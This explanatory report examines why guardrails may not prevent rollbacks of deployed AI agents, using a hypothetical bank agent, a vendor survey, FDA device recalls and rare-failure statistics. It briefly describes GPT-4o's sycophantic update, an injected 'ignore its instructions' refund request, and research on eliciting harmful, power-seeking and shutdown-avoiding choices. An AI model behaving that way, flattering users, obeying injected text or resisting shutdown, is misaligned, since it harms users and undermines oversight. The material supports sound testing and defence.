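# Why guardrails may fail to prevent rollbacks of deployed AI systems

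## What guardrails, release tests and rollbacks are

Companies generally test customer-facing AI systems before release and add guardrails, which are controls that check, block, limit or redirect a model's inputs, outputs or actions while it runs. Many still withdraw the systems later. Sinch, a vendor of customer-messaging services, reports in its survey *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) that 74% of firms with a live AI agent had rolled one back or shut one down over a "governance failure". The share was 81% among firms that called their guardrails fully mature.

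Here, an agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task rather than only answering questions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model, the tools it can use (such as a database query or a refund function) and written instructions. For example, a hypothetical bank's support agent handles one million conversations a day. It can read account data to tell a customer whether a payment has cleared, and it can change the customer's address on file. It runs in production, which means it serves real users and works with real data. At one million conversations a day, a fault that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 still affects about ten customers a day.

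The bank's agent is more exposed than most because it serves outside customers. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed practitioners working on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Finance and banking was one of the most common fields, but only 40% of the systems served outside customers, while 52% served a company's own employees, who can catch an error before it does much damage. People in the researchers' professional networks are probably overrepresented among the respondents, so the percentages are a rough guide to practice.

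### One release from start to finish

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its ChatGPT assistant, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the release, including the checks the company ran beforehand and the result of each.

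The first step is offline evaluation, a test on a fixed set of prompts or tasks without live users. OpenAI has such sets for areas including mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. Engineers can compare the scores from one version to the next, but the scores cover only questions chosen in advance. For the bank, the set might hold a few thousand past enquiries with agreed answers. Three quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, live comparisons and monitoring. Five teams had built their own, mostly from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

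In expert testing, people who know how the model should behave spend time talking to it and judge its responses. They can notice a problem for which nobody has written a test, but they see few conversations, and their impressions are hard to weigh against a score. In April 2025, OpenAI's offline results looked good, but some of its testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some form of human judgement is the most common method in the field. Of the 31 systems for which Pan and colleagues have answers on this point, 74% depended on people to check outputs and 52% used a second language model as a judge, often in combination.

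OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch. These mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The company also tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release.

Next came an A/B test, a live comparison in which some users get the new version and others the old one. It averages evidence from real users, such as thumbs up and thumbs down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users who tried the GPT-4o update seemed to like it. But what people prefer may not be good for them, or even correct. A bank customer who receives a friendly but wrong answer about an overdraft fee may well press thumbs up. OpenAI had to weigh the favourable results against the unease of a few testers, and it decided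 to launch the update.

In a staged rollout, a company releases a version to a small share of users and widens access if no problem appears. If the bank starts at 1%, the new version handles 10,000 conversations on its first day; at 10% it handles 100,000. Each step tests the version on more ordinary traffic while most customers still use the old one. This only helps if somebody checks the results between steps. OpenAI began its rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. According to its account, it monitored the update over the two days after the rollout was complete.

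Monitoring means watching the live system for signs of trouble. OpenAI did this through usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. This was a repair rather than a rollback, because the new model stayed in service. On Monday OpenAI began the rollback, returning all users to the previous version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

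### Where guardrails sit in the path of a request

Suppose a customer writes to the bank's agent to say she has moved and to give her new address. Input guardrails check her message first. OpenAI lists several kinds: a classifier that flags off-topic requests, another that looks for attempts to subvert the agent, a moderation filter for abuse and threats, and simple rules such as length limits and lists of banned terms. Some of the classifiers are small language models. The guardrails are meant to stop messages such as one telling the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000.

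These checks can run before the main model starts or alongside it. *Guardrails and human review*, in OpenAI's developer documentation, recommends making the model wait for the checks when starting it would be costly or risky. Running both at once gives the customer a faster reply, but the model may have already started work when a check finds a problem.

The message then reaches the model together with the system prompt, where the bank can write rules, for instance that the agent must not give investment advice. A rule in the prompt takes almost no work to add and covers situations that are hard to express as a filter, but it works only as far as the model follows it. Operators with much to forbid write long prompts. About half of the systems in the survey by Pan and colleagues had prompts of under 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while a few had prompts of more than 10,000.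 The interviews suggest that the long prompts belong mainly to agents that deal with outside clients.

The model has to call a tool to change the address, so the bank can impose limits there that hold whatever the model writes. It can give the agent only the logged-in customer's access rights, so that the database rejects a request for somebody else's balance. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave its agent the same permissions as its users. Another gave its agent read-only access, so it could draft bug reports for engineers but not change the live system. The bank can also add a check to the tool that inspects the proposed address before the change or the result afterwards.

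OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can write data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Looking up a balance would rate low on most of these criteria, though it exposes private data. An address change is harder to rate because the bank can correct the record in seconds but cannot easily recover a new card it has already posted to the wrong house.

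The bank can require human approval for the riskier tools. In OpenAI's toolkit, the agent stops before the action, the software saves the state of the run, and the agent resumes once a person has approved or rejected the request. Frequent human involvement is normal in deployed agents. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of them take ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes. This is harder to arrange at the bank's scale. If one conversation in a hundred involves a change of address, staff would have 10,000 requests to review every day, and the bank would be tempted to require approval only for cases that look unusual.

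The output guardrails run last. They check the reply before the customer sees it, looking for personal data that should not be there or language the bank would not want to be associated with.

A firm can have all of these and still leave some steps unchecked. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final reply, and tool guardrails only on the tools a developer has attached them to. If the bank uses one agent to sort enquiries and a second to handle accounts, the input guardrail checks the customer's message to the first agent but not what that agent passes to the second. OpenAI advises putting the validation next to the tool that causes the effect.

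### What people call a rollback

Strictly, a rollback means returning an AI system to an earlier version, or withdrawing it, after it has reached users. In practice, people use the word, or near-synonyms such as "scaling back" and "reversing", for at least four kinds of events.

One kind of rollback is reverting to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. For the bank, a version includes the model, the system prompt, the tools and the guardrail settings, and engineers can revert any of them. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) counted reversals of both code and configuration as rollbacks. Together, these ended 15.2% of the high-severity incidents they studied at Microsoft. Reverting requires an earlier version without the fault, which a newly launched agent may not have.

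A company can also switch off one feature and leave the rest running. In January 2025, Apple disabled its AI summaries of phone notifications for news and entertainment apps after media outlets and press groups complained about false alerts, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Other kinds of app kept the summaries, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025). Chen and colleagues classify disabling a faulty feature as a configuration fix rather than a rollback, but a manager answering a survey might reasonably call it a rollback.

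Withdrawing a whole agent is the most drastic of the four. New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in 2023, and reporters found in 2024 that it gave advice that would have led them to break the law, for example by taking a cut of their workers' tips. The city kept it online, added disclaimers, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions it would answer. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a new mayor, looking for savings, later singled it out as "functionally unusable" and expensive. The city had taken it down by early February 2026.

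The fourth event is returning work to people, which may not involve any change to the AI system. Commonwealth Bank in Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because of a new AI voice bot, then reversed the decision the following month. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* disputes the bank's claim that the bot had reduced call volumes, saying that calls were rising and team leaders were having to answer them. According to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI driven job cuts, admits error*, the bank said it had not considered everything relevant when it declared the jobs redundant. This admission was about staffing and does not show how well the bot worked. The payments company Klarna also began hiring human agents again in 2025 while its chatbot continued to handle routine enquiries, according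 to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*.

Real cases do not always fit one heading. In August 2026, the pharmacy chain Kinney Drugs switched patient calls from its AI assistant back to its earlier touch-tone menu but kept the assistant for other prescription work (Valley News, *Kinney Drugs scales back AI*, 2026).

All of these differ from a repair made while the system keeps running, such as OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt change or New York's two years of patches. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists options for developers of the most capable models, from blocking particular users, through limits on how often people can use the model, on its features and on its permitted uses, to full removal from the market. The list includes output filters, so a new guardrail can itself be the repair. The paper also allows for withdrawing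 earlier versions along with the current one when it is unclear that going back would fix the problem.

### One reply or the whole system

Operators install a guardrail to prevent harm from individual outputs or actions. A rollback is a decision about the whole system, and the people who make it consider more than whether any particular reply was harmful. The bank's address check covers one customer and one address each time it runs. If the bank's managers meet to discuss a rollback, they are deciding whether the agent should keep handling a million conversations a day.

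Operators may roll back a system whose guardrails worked, or keep one running after its guardrails failed. Kinney's president defended the security of the pharmacy's assistant but scaled it back anyway because the customer experience was not right. Much of GPT-4o's flattery would have looked harmless in any single reply; the problem was the overall tendency. New York's chatbot stayed up for about two years after reporters had shown that it gave unlawful advice, and was taken down when the city needed money. At the bank, a guardrail might miss one fraudulent change of address, and the managers might compensate the customer, tighten the check and leave the agent running. Or the check might work as designed against fraud but turn away so many genuine customers that the managers withdraw the agent. Firms with mature guardrails can therefore have a high rollback rate even if those guardrails stop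 most of the harmful replies they were built to stop.

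## The survey that found more rollbacks among firms with mature guardrails

Sinch found a rollback rate of 74% among all firms with a live agent and 81% among those with fully mature guardrails. How far this supports the conclusion that guardrails do not prevent rollbacks depends on who answered the survey, what Sinch asked them, and how the firms with mature guardrails differ from the rest.

### Who answered and what they reported

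The survey covered 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries, about a quarter of them in the United States, according to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026). All were responsible for AI in customer communications at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in financial services, healthcare, retail, telecommunications, technology or professional services. Sinch screened out organisations that neither used such AI nor planned to. An independent panel supplied the respondents and did not identify them by vendor. The fieldwork took place in January 2026, although Sinch's May press release (2026) extends it into February.

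Sinch, which paid for the survey, sells communications infrastructure. *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), the Sinch article that launched the results, argues that satisfaction with such infrastructure predicts success with AI better than guardrails or spending do. Its evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction and confidence in deployment. But Sinch also reports that confident firms roll back about as often as the others, so confidence is a poor measure of success.

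The 74% applies only to the 62% of respondents whose organisations had an agent in production, roughly 1,570 people. As a share of everyone surveyed, it comes to 46%. People often omit this qualification when they repeat the figure. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*, for example, reported that three-quarters of companies had rolled back or shut down a customer-service agent.

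In Sinch's survey, 31% of respondents reported a rollback because of leaked customer data, 22% because of hallucination or "brand risk", 16% because of lack of auditability and 4% because of other governance failures. Lack of auditability means that the firm could not reconstruct what its agent had done or why. A further 24% had never had such a rollback, and 2% did not know. The four reasons add up to 73%, although 74% reported a rollback, presumably because of rounding.

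These percentages are shares of all firms with a live agent, although Sinch's commentary sometimes describes them as shares of rollbacks. Among firms that had rolled back an agent, about 42% cited data leakage, 30% hallucination or brand risk, and 22% lack of auditability. The answers add up to one reason per firm, so a company that withdrew one agent over a leak and another over false statements is counted under only one of those reasons.

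Sinch also asked respondents how ready they thought their organisations were to let agents talk to customers on their own. Half were very confident and another 40% somewhat confident, and 75% of the confident respondents had been through a rollback. Sinch concludes that confidence does not protect against rollbacks. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because a group that makes up nine-tenths of the sample will always have a rate close to the average. If nine-tenths of respondents at firms with live agents were also confident, the rate for the remaining tenth could be anywhere from about 55% to 75% because of rounding alone.

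Rates vary more by industry. Technology companies had the lowest rate, at 66%, followed by financial services, at 69%. Healthcare was one percentage point above the average, and professional services had the highest rate, at 85%. The regional editions of Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* show about as wide a spread between regions. The European figures cover only the United Kingdom, France and Germany.

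| Region | Respondents | Had an agent in production | Of those, had rolled one back | Of those, cited data leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 824 | 64% | 63% | 23% |
| Europe | 581 | 55% | 70% | 26% |
| Asia-Pacific | 586 | 67% | 83% | 38% |
| Latin America | 536 | 63% | 82% | 41% |

Almost all of the regional variation comes from data leakage. The rate for all other causes, which is the second-to-last column minus the last, is between 40% and 45% in every region. The same holds for the two Latin American countries that Sinch reports separately. Mexico had a rollback rate of 85% and Brazil 80%, but without data leakage both rates are 41%. The reason firms in some regions roll back more often seems to be specific to personal data. It could be the law, the quality of the firms' data systems, or how readily managers describe an incident as a leak.

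### What the survey can measure

Sinch asked whether an organisation had ever rolled back or shut down a deployed agent because of a governance failure. A firm that withdrew one small chatbot for an afternoon in 2024 would answer "yes", as would a firm that has withdrawn six agents for good. After one rollback, a firm's answer stays "yes" however well it does afterwards, so the share of "yes" answers in a given group of firms cannot fall as they gain experience. Sinch presents it as a discovery that the rate does not decline with experience, but the wording of the question more or less guarantees this.

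Respondents judged for themselves how mature their guardrails were. At the hypothetical bank, the head of customer service might call the guardrails fully mature because the bank has switched on every filter its supplier offers. A security engineer might not call them fully mature until every tool the agent can use has a check on it. The survey found a similar difference in healthcare, where 36% of top executives described their guardrails as fully mature, compared with 18% of the directors and managers who build them, according to Sinch's *The visibility gap that’s dividing leaders* (2026).

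Respondents also differ in what they know about rollbacks. 78% of technical leaders reported them, compared with 69% of business leaders. This nine-point gap is wider than the seven-point gap Sinch highlights between firms with fully mature guardrails and the average. Respondents' jobs cannot fully explain the higher rate at those firms, because even a group made up entirely of technical leaders would be expected to report 78% rather than 81%. Sinch describes the two groups of leaders as working at the same organisations. If some of them do, several answers may describe one company, and a single rollback may be counted more than once.

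Sinch does not publish the number of firms in the fully mature group or any margins of error, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to chance. Suppose a quarter of the firms with live agents called their guardrails fully mature. The average of 74% includes these firms, so the rate for the other three-quarters would be about 72%, compared with 81% for the mature group. That group would contain about 390 firms, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be roughly five points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. If only one firm in twenty belonged to the group, the difference would be about seven points with a margin of about nine, and it could easily be due to chance. Both calculations treat the panel as a random sample of large firms, which probably understates the uncertainty.

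Sinch mentions regression models, which could compare firms of the same size, industry and country, but it has published only simple percentages and a few correlations, without any such controls. It analysed 4,656 pairs of variables. Even if none were related, about 230 would pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance. The link between guardrails and rollbacks may well be real, but a reader cannot tell whether Sinch set out to test it or noticed it among the thousands of pairs.

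### Why firms with mature guardrails might report more rollbacks

Sinch attributes the result to better detection, arguing that firms with mature guardrails also tend to have better monitoring and so notice failures that other firms miss. Small differences in detection would be enough to produce this result. Suppose that 90% of firms in each group have a failure that warrants withdrawing an agent, and that every firm that detects such a failure withdraws the agent. If ordinary firms detect the failure in 80% of cases and firms with mature guardrails detect it in 90%, then 72% of ordinary firms will report a rollback, compared with 81% of firms with mature guardrails.

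Even if this explanation is right, at least 81% of the firms with mature guardrails must have had a failure, because a firm can only roll back over a failure it has had. Sinch's *The rollback rate is the wrong metric* argues that organisations with no rollbacks are probably failing at the same rate without knowing it. If so, mature guardrails help firms find failures but don't reduce the number of firms that have them.

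The word "ever" in the question causes another difficulty, because a firm with poor monitoring can miss most of its failures, catch one, and answer "yes" just as a well-monitored firm would. A firm that has five serious failures and a 50% chance of noticing each has a 97% chance of noticing at least one. Better detection can therefore explain the gap only if serious failures are rare within each firm, or if weak monitoring never reveals certain kinds of failure.

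A simpler explanation is that firms with mature guardrails may have more agents, or may have had them for longer, and so have had more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each agent has an independent 30% chance of a rollback. A firm with four agents then has a 76% chance of at least one rollback (1 − 0.7⁴), and a firm with five has an 83% chance. One additional agent is enough to produce the gap in the survey, even if every agent is equally likely to fail. In practice, agents at the same company often share a model, a customer database and a set of guardrails, so they are likely to fail together. The more often they do, the less an additional agent raises the chance of at least one rollback.

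Rollbacks may also lead firms to develop mature guardrails. A company whose agent has leaked customers' addresses has an obvious reason to improve its controls. Suppose that 740 of 1,000 firms with live agents have had a rollback, and that 30% of those 740 then bring their guardrails to full maturity, compared with 20% of the other 260. Mature guardrails would then be in place at 222 firms that had a rollback and 52 that had not. Of these 274 firms, 81% would have had a rollback, in every case before their guardrails were mature. The survey's result would then be no evidence of how well mature guardrails work.

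Firms that take guardrails seriously may also tolerate fewer faults. Two banks might each discover that an agent has told one customer another customer's balance. One fixes the fault overnight with the agent still running, while the other takes the agent offline for a month, which counts as a rollback. Greg Carlucci, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, made a similar point to Customer Experience Dive, saying the high rate was almost a positive because it came from organisations that wanted to get their agents right.

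Finally, the guardrails may not work, or may not work on the failures that lead to rollbacks. Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, argued in the press release that if governance were the fix, "the most mature teams would roll back less, not more". This would follow only if the teams were otherwise alike. Suppose good guardrails cut each agent's chance of a rollback from 40% to 30%. A firm with two agents and poor guardrails has a 64% chance of at least one rollback, while a firm with five agents and good guardrails has an 83% chance. The second firm is more likely to report a rollback because it has more agents, even though each agent is less likely to be rolled back. A company might also give an agent riskier work because it trusts the guardrails, for instance by letting it change an address as well as read one.

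### Testing the explanations against the survey's own results

Technology firms have the lowest rollback rate of any industry, at 66%. Neither detection nor exposure easily explains this, since one would expect these firms to have good monitoring and to have started early. Their rate is eight points below the average, and the difference is probably real, because the margin of error is about six points if about 62% of them have live agents, as in the whole sample.

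The rollback rate in financial services is also below average, but only by five points, with a margin of error of about five. Sinch reports that each step up in guardrail maturity makes a financial firm twice as likely to be at the most advanced level of deployment. This supports one half of the exposure explanation, that mature guardrails and wide deployment go together, but it does not explain the industry's lower rate. Guardrails at banks and technology companies may prevent enough failures to outweigh the additional exposure. These firms may also choose safer tasks for their agents, and the survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

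Asia-Pacific has the highest rollback rate of any region, and Sinch reports that organisations there use or plan to use AI across 3.6 communication channels on average, against 3.3 worldwide. This difference in exposure is too small to explain the higher rollback rate. If each channel is treated as a separate agent, with the chance of a rollback set so that 3.3 channels give the worldwide rate of 74%, then 3.6 channels give 77%, compared with the 83% reported. Mexico had a higher rollback rate than Brazil, as noted above, although only 49% of its organisations had reached production, compared with 76% in Brazil. This is weak evidence against exposure, because the share of firms with a live agent does not show how many agents each firm has or how long they have been running.

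The regions differ mainly in data leakage, which is a more general problem for both explanations. A firm with better monitoring, or with more agents, should find more failures of most kinds. The regional pattern looks more like a difference in privacy law or in tolerance for leaks. Sinch attributes the 90% rate in France partly to enforcement by the national privacy regulator. It would be useful to know whether firms with fully mature guardrails also differ from the rest mainly in data leakage, or in every kind of failure.

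Other results do support the detection explanation. Technical leaders, who are closer to the systems, report more rollbacks than business leaders, which suggests that better information raises the count. However, 16% of firms withdrew an agent because they could not audit it, so at these firms poor visibility added to the count instead of lowering it.

Sinch does not apply its explanation consistently. Its European edition credits the region's privacy rules with preventing incidents, because data leaks lead to fewer rollbacks there than elsewhere. Its North American edition describes the region with the lowest rollback rate as deploying "with the most success". If few rollbacks mean success in North America, they cannot also mean poor monitoring whenever a firm has immature guardrails.

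There is some indirect evidence that rollbacks lead firms to build better guardrails. In Sinch's *Investing in trust isn’t enough* (2026), 38% of engineering teams with agents in production spend most of their time on guardrails, compared with 29% of teams that have not yet launched. Sinch says controls have to be rebuilt when something breaks, which fits this explanation. But the figures would look the same if teams simply added controls with each new agent. Sinch also found that 91% of firms with a rollback had evaluated or were evaluating a new communications provider, so a rollback may well prompt firms to change how they run their systems. The difference is modest, though, since 86% of all respondents had at least talked to other providers.

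On this evidence, exposure and reverse causation deserve at least as much weight as detection in explaining the result. They arise easily when the question is whether something has ever happened, and they don't depend on hidden failures that nobody has measured.

Better data could separate the explanations. The most helpful would be the date of each rollback and the date the guardrails reached their current state. An analyst could then remove reverse causation by counting only the rollbacks that came afterwards. With the number of agents, their launch dates and their traffic, the analyst could also compare rollbacks per agent per year, instead of relying on a single "yes" for the whole firm.

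To test detection, independent reviewers would have to apply the same criteria to random samples of conversations from firms with good and bad guardrails. If detection is the explanation, they would find similar numbers of serious failures at both kinds of firm, but the firms with good guardrails would already know about more of them. Tolerance is easier to test, since researchers could describe the same incident to managers at each firm and ask whether they would withdraw the agent. To find out whether the guardrails work, a firm would need to compare similar agents with and without a control, ideally assigning the control at random.

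### Other counts of withdrawn AI systems

A survey by the AI company CambrianEdge, also from 2026, produced a much lower figure. It covered 775 professionals at 104 organisations, and 18% of the organisations, or about 19, had rolled back or abandoned AI initiatives, according to the news agency ANI's *AI Rollback* (2026).

Different definitions probably explain most of the gap between 18% and 74%. CambrianEdge counted AI initiatives of any kind, including those for a company's own staff, and its sample mixed large enterprises with startups, law firms and schools. Insurance Edge's *New Study Looks at Potential AI Workflow Failures* (2026) says organisations had rolled back or abandoned initiatives "entirely", because quality collapsed or they failed to get people to use them. A bank that withdrew its agent for a week after a data leak would count as a rollback in Sinch's survey but perhaps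 not in CambrianEdge's. The denominators also differ, so CambrianEdge's 18% is most comparable to Sinch's 46% of all respondents, rather than its 74% of those with live agents.

CambrianEdge also found that 71% of organisations with a defined procedure for handing AI-generated work to a human reviewer reported success with their projects, compared with 38% of those without one. This suggests the opposite of Sinch's result, but it has the same weaknesses: respondents judged their own success, and well-run organisations may be better at both procedures and projects.

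Rollbacks are better documented for medical devices, because manufacturers answer to a regulator and recalls are dated. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) recall database in November 2024 for all 950 AI-enabled devices the agency had cleared. They found recalls for 60 devices, or 6.3%. A recall can mean correcting a product or removing it, so the term is about as broad as "rollback".

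The rate is far below 74% partly because it is measured per device rather than per company. A manufacturer with 20 devices, each with an independent 6.3% chance of a recall, would have a 73% chance of at least one recall.

Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events for the 60 devices, since one device can have several. Of these events, 43% came within a year of clearance, but only 3.4% of all devices had a recall in their first year. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the events. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency could not confirm the study's numbers, but the paper's percentages agree with its counts, and a later study of largely the same devices found a similar recall rate.

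Many of the devices had reached the market with little clinical testing, because the usual FDA route does not require a prospective trial, which follows new patients. Lee and colleagues sorted the devices by whether the FDA's summaries reported no validation, validation on existing data or a prospective trial. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type, clearance period and medical specialty.

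Manufacturer type was even more strongly associated with recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. But large companies also tend to sell more units to more hospitals, so they have more users who might discover a fault, and similar differences in exposure and detection complicate the Sinch survey. Lee and colleagues' study also relied on what companies had made public about their testing, and it left out software updates that weren't labelled as recalls.

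The later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. That difference shrank considerably once the researchers allowed for other features of the devices, such as whether they combined software with hardware. For a typical device, the estimated chance of recall within a year was then 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges for the two estimates overlap almost completely.

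Both studies concern testing before release rather than guardrails, and most of the devices analyse medical images rather than respond to customers. The studies suggest that products with more evidence behind them have somewhat fewer recalls, though perhaps for reasons other than the testing. Testing also does not prevent every recall. In the later study, manufacturers recalled 13 of the 505 devices that had a clinical performance study.

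## Failures that tests before release miss

A test can miss a failure because it is too rare to turn up in the sample, or because nobody set out to measure it. Running more tests helps with rare failures, though the number needed quickly becomes impractical. More tests do not help when they measure the wrong thing.

### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose the bank's agent fails in a fraction p of its conversations. Each conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so n independent conversations all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

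Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI safety tests and credits its formal treatment to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the bank runs 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, or 300 failures in one million daily conversations. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show that.

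| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at the bank | Chance of missing a 1-in-100,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 5% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | close to 0 |

To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the bank needs about three million tests without a failure, as many conversations as its customers have in three days. At one minute per test, checking the results would take one person 50,000 hours, or more than 25 years of work. A single failure in 10,000 tests raises the upper bound from 300 failures a day to about 470. If the bank then fixes the fault, the old tests count towards the new version of the agent only if the fix changed nothing else.

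All of this assumes that the test cases are independent and that the bank draws them at random from live traffic, for instance by replaying real conversations. Ten rewordings of one question about overdraft fees are not ten independent tests. If 2% of live conversations concern joint accounts and the test set contains none, the tests place no limit on the failure rate in those 20,000 conversations a day. Public benchmarks resemble the bank's traffic even less. A clean run on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, gives an upper bound of about 0.57% on the failure rate, but only for harmful requests like those in the set.

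Small tests are still informative about common failures. Kaur compares a model with a safer one that fails half as often. If the failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to produce a clean run on 520 prompts. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so a clean run is weak evidence of which model the tester has. Even with 100,000 prompts, the safer model is less than twice as likely to produce a clean run if the other model's failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, which would mean 14 failures a day at the bank.

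For rare harms, Kaur recommends making each test better at telling safe models from unsafe ones instead of running more tests. In an invented example, a red-team campaign (an organised attempt to provoke failures) would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One unsuccessful campaign would then provide as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts. The bank could use such a campaign to find out whether fraudsters can talk the agent into changing an address, but it would still not know how often ordinary customers will run into a fault.

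Asking each question only once can also miss failures, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request and the randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

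Wording also made a large difference, even when nobody was trying to trick the model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer. For the worst of 25 plain paraphrases, the chance was 28%. Few bank customers make requests like these, but a customer with an ordinary question may also use wording that the test set did not include.

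### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

If the bank can't run three million tests, it might try to extrapolate from a few thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting failures in a large deployment from a test in which none occurred. The method estimates the probability that each query will produce a failure, called the query's elicitation probability, instead of recording whether it did. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries where this probability is highest.

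The method borrows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of rare floods. It assumes that the highest elicitation probabilities follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution. If only one query in n has an elicitation probability above p, then −log p shrinks as a power of n, so plotting −log p against n on logarithmic scales gives a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger values of n.

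Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one in 10⁶ chance of producing a failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has dropped by a third, from 6 to 4. The method extrapolates this trend, so the exponent drops by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have about a one in 460 chance of producing a failure, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

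In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries rather than only the worst ones. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they encourage a company to release a system it should hold back.

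To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment with freely sampled answers, the method predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and 75% of its predictions were correct. Jones and colleagues also tested a setting closer to the bank's. The system prompt made the model an assistant for a field such as sales or medicine, and multiple-choice questions gave it chances to seek power or avoid being shut down. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average.

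The method assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution, and that the test is large enough to reach the part of the tail where the straight line holds. Jones and colleagues checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, a ratio that a bank with 10,000 test queries would pass after ten days. They expect the method to work at larger ratios too.

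Estimating a one-in-10,000 chance that a query elicits a harmful answer by repeating the query takes tens of thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling instead. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer to correct for how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination in reply to harmless questions. But it requires access to the model's weights, which a bank that rents its model from a developer doesn't have. The experiments also covered only single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

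*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by sampling only from the original model, but devoting more of the sampling to half-written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. The method identifies these answers from the model's internal representations, so a bank without access to those could not use it either. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

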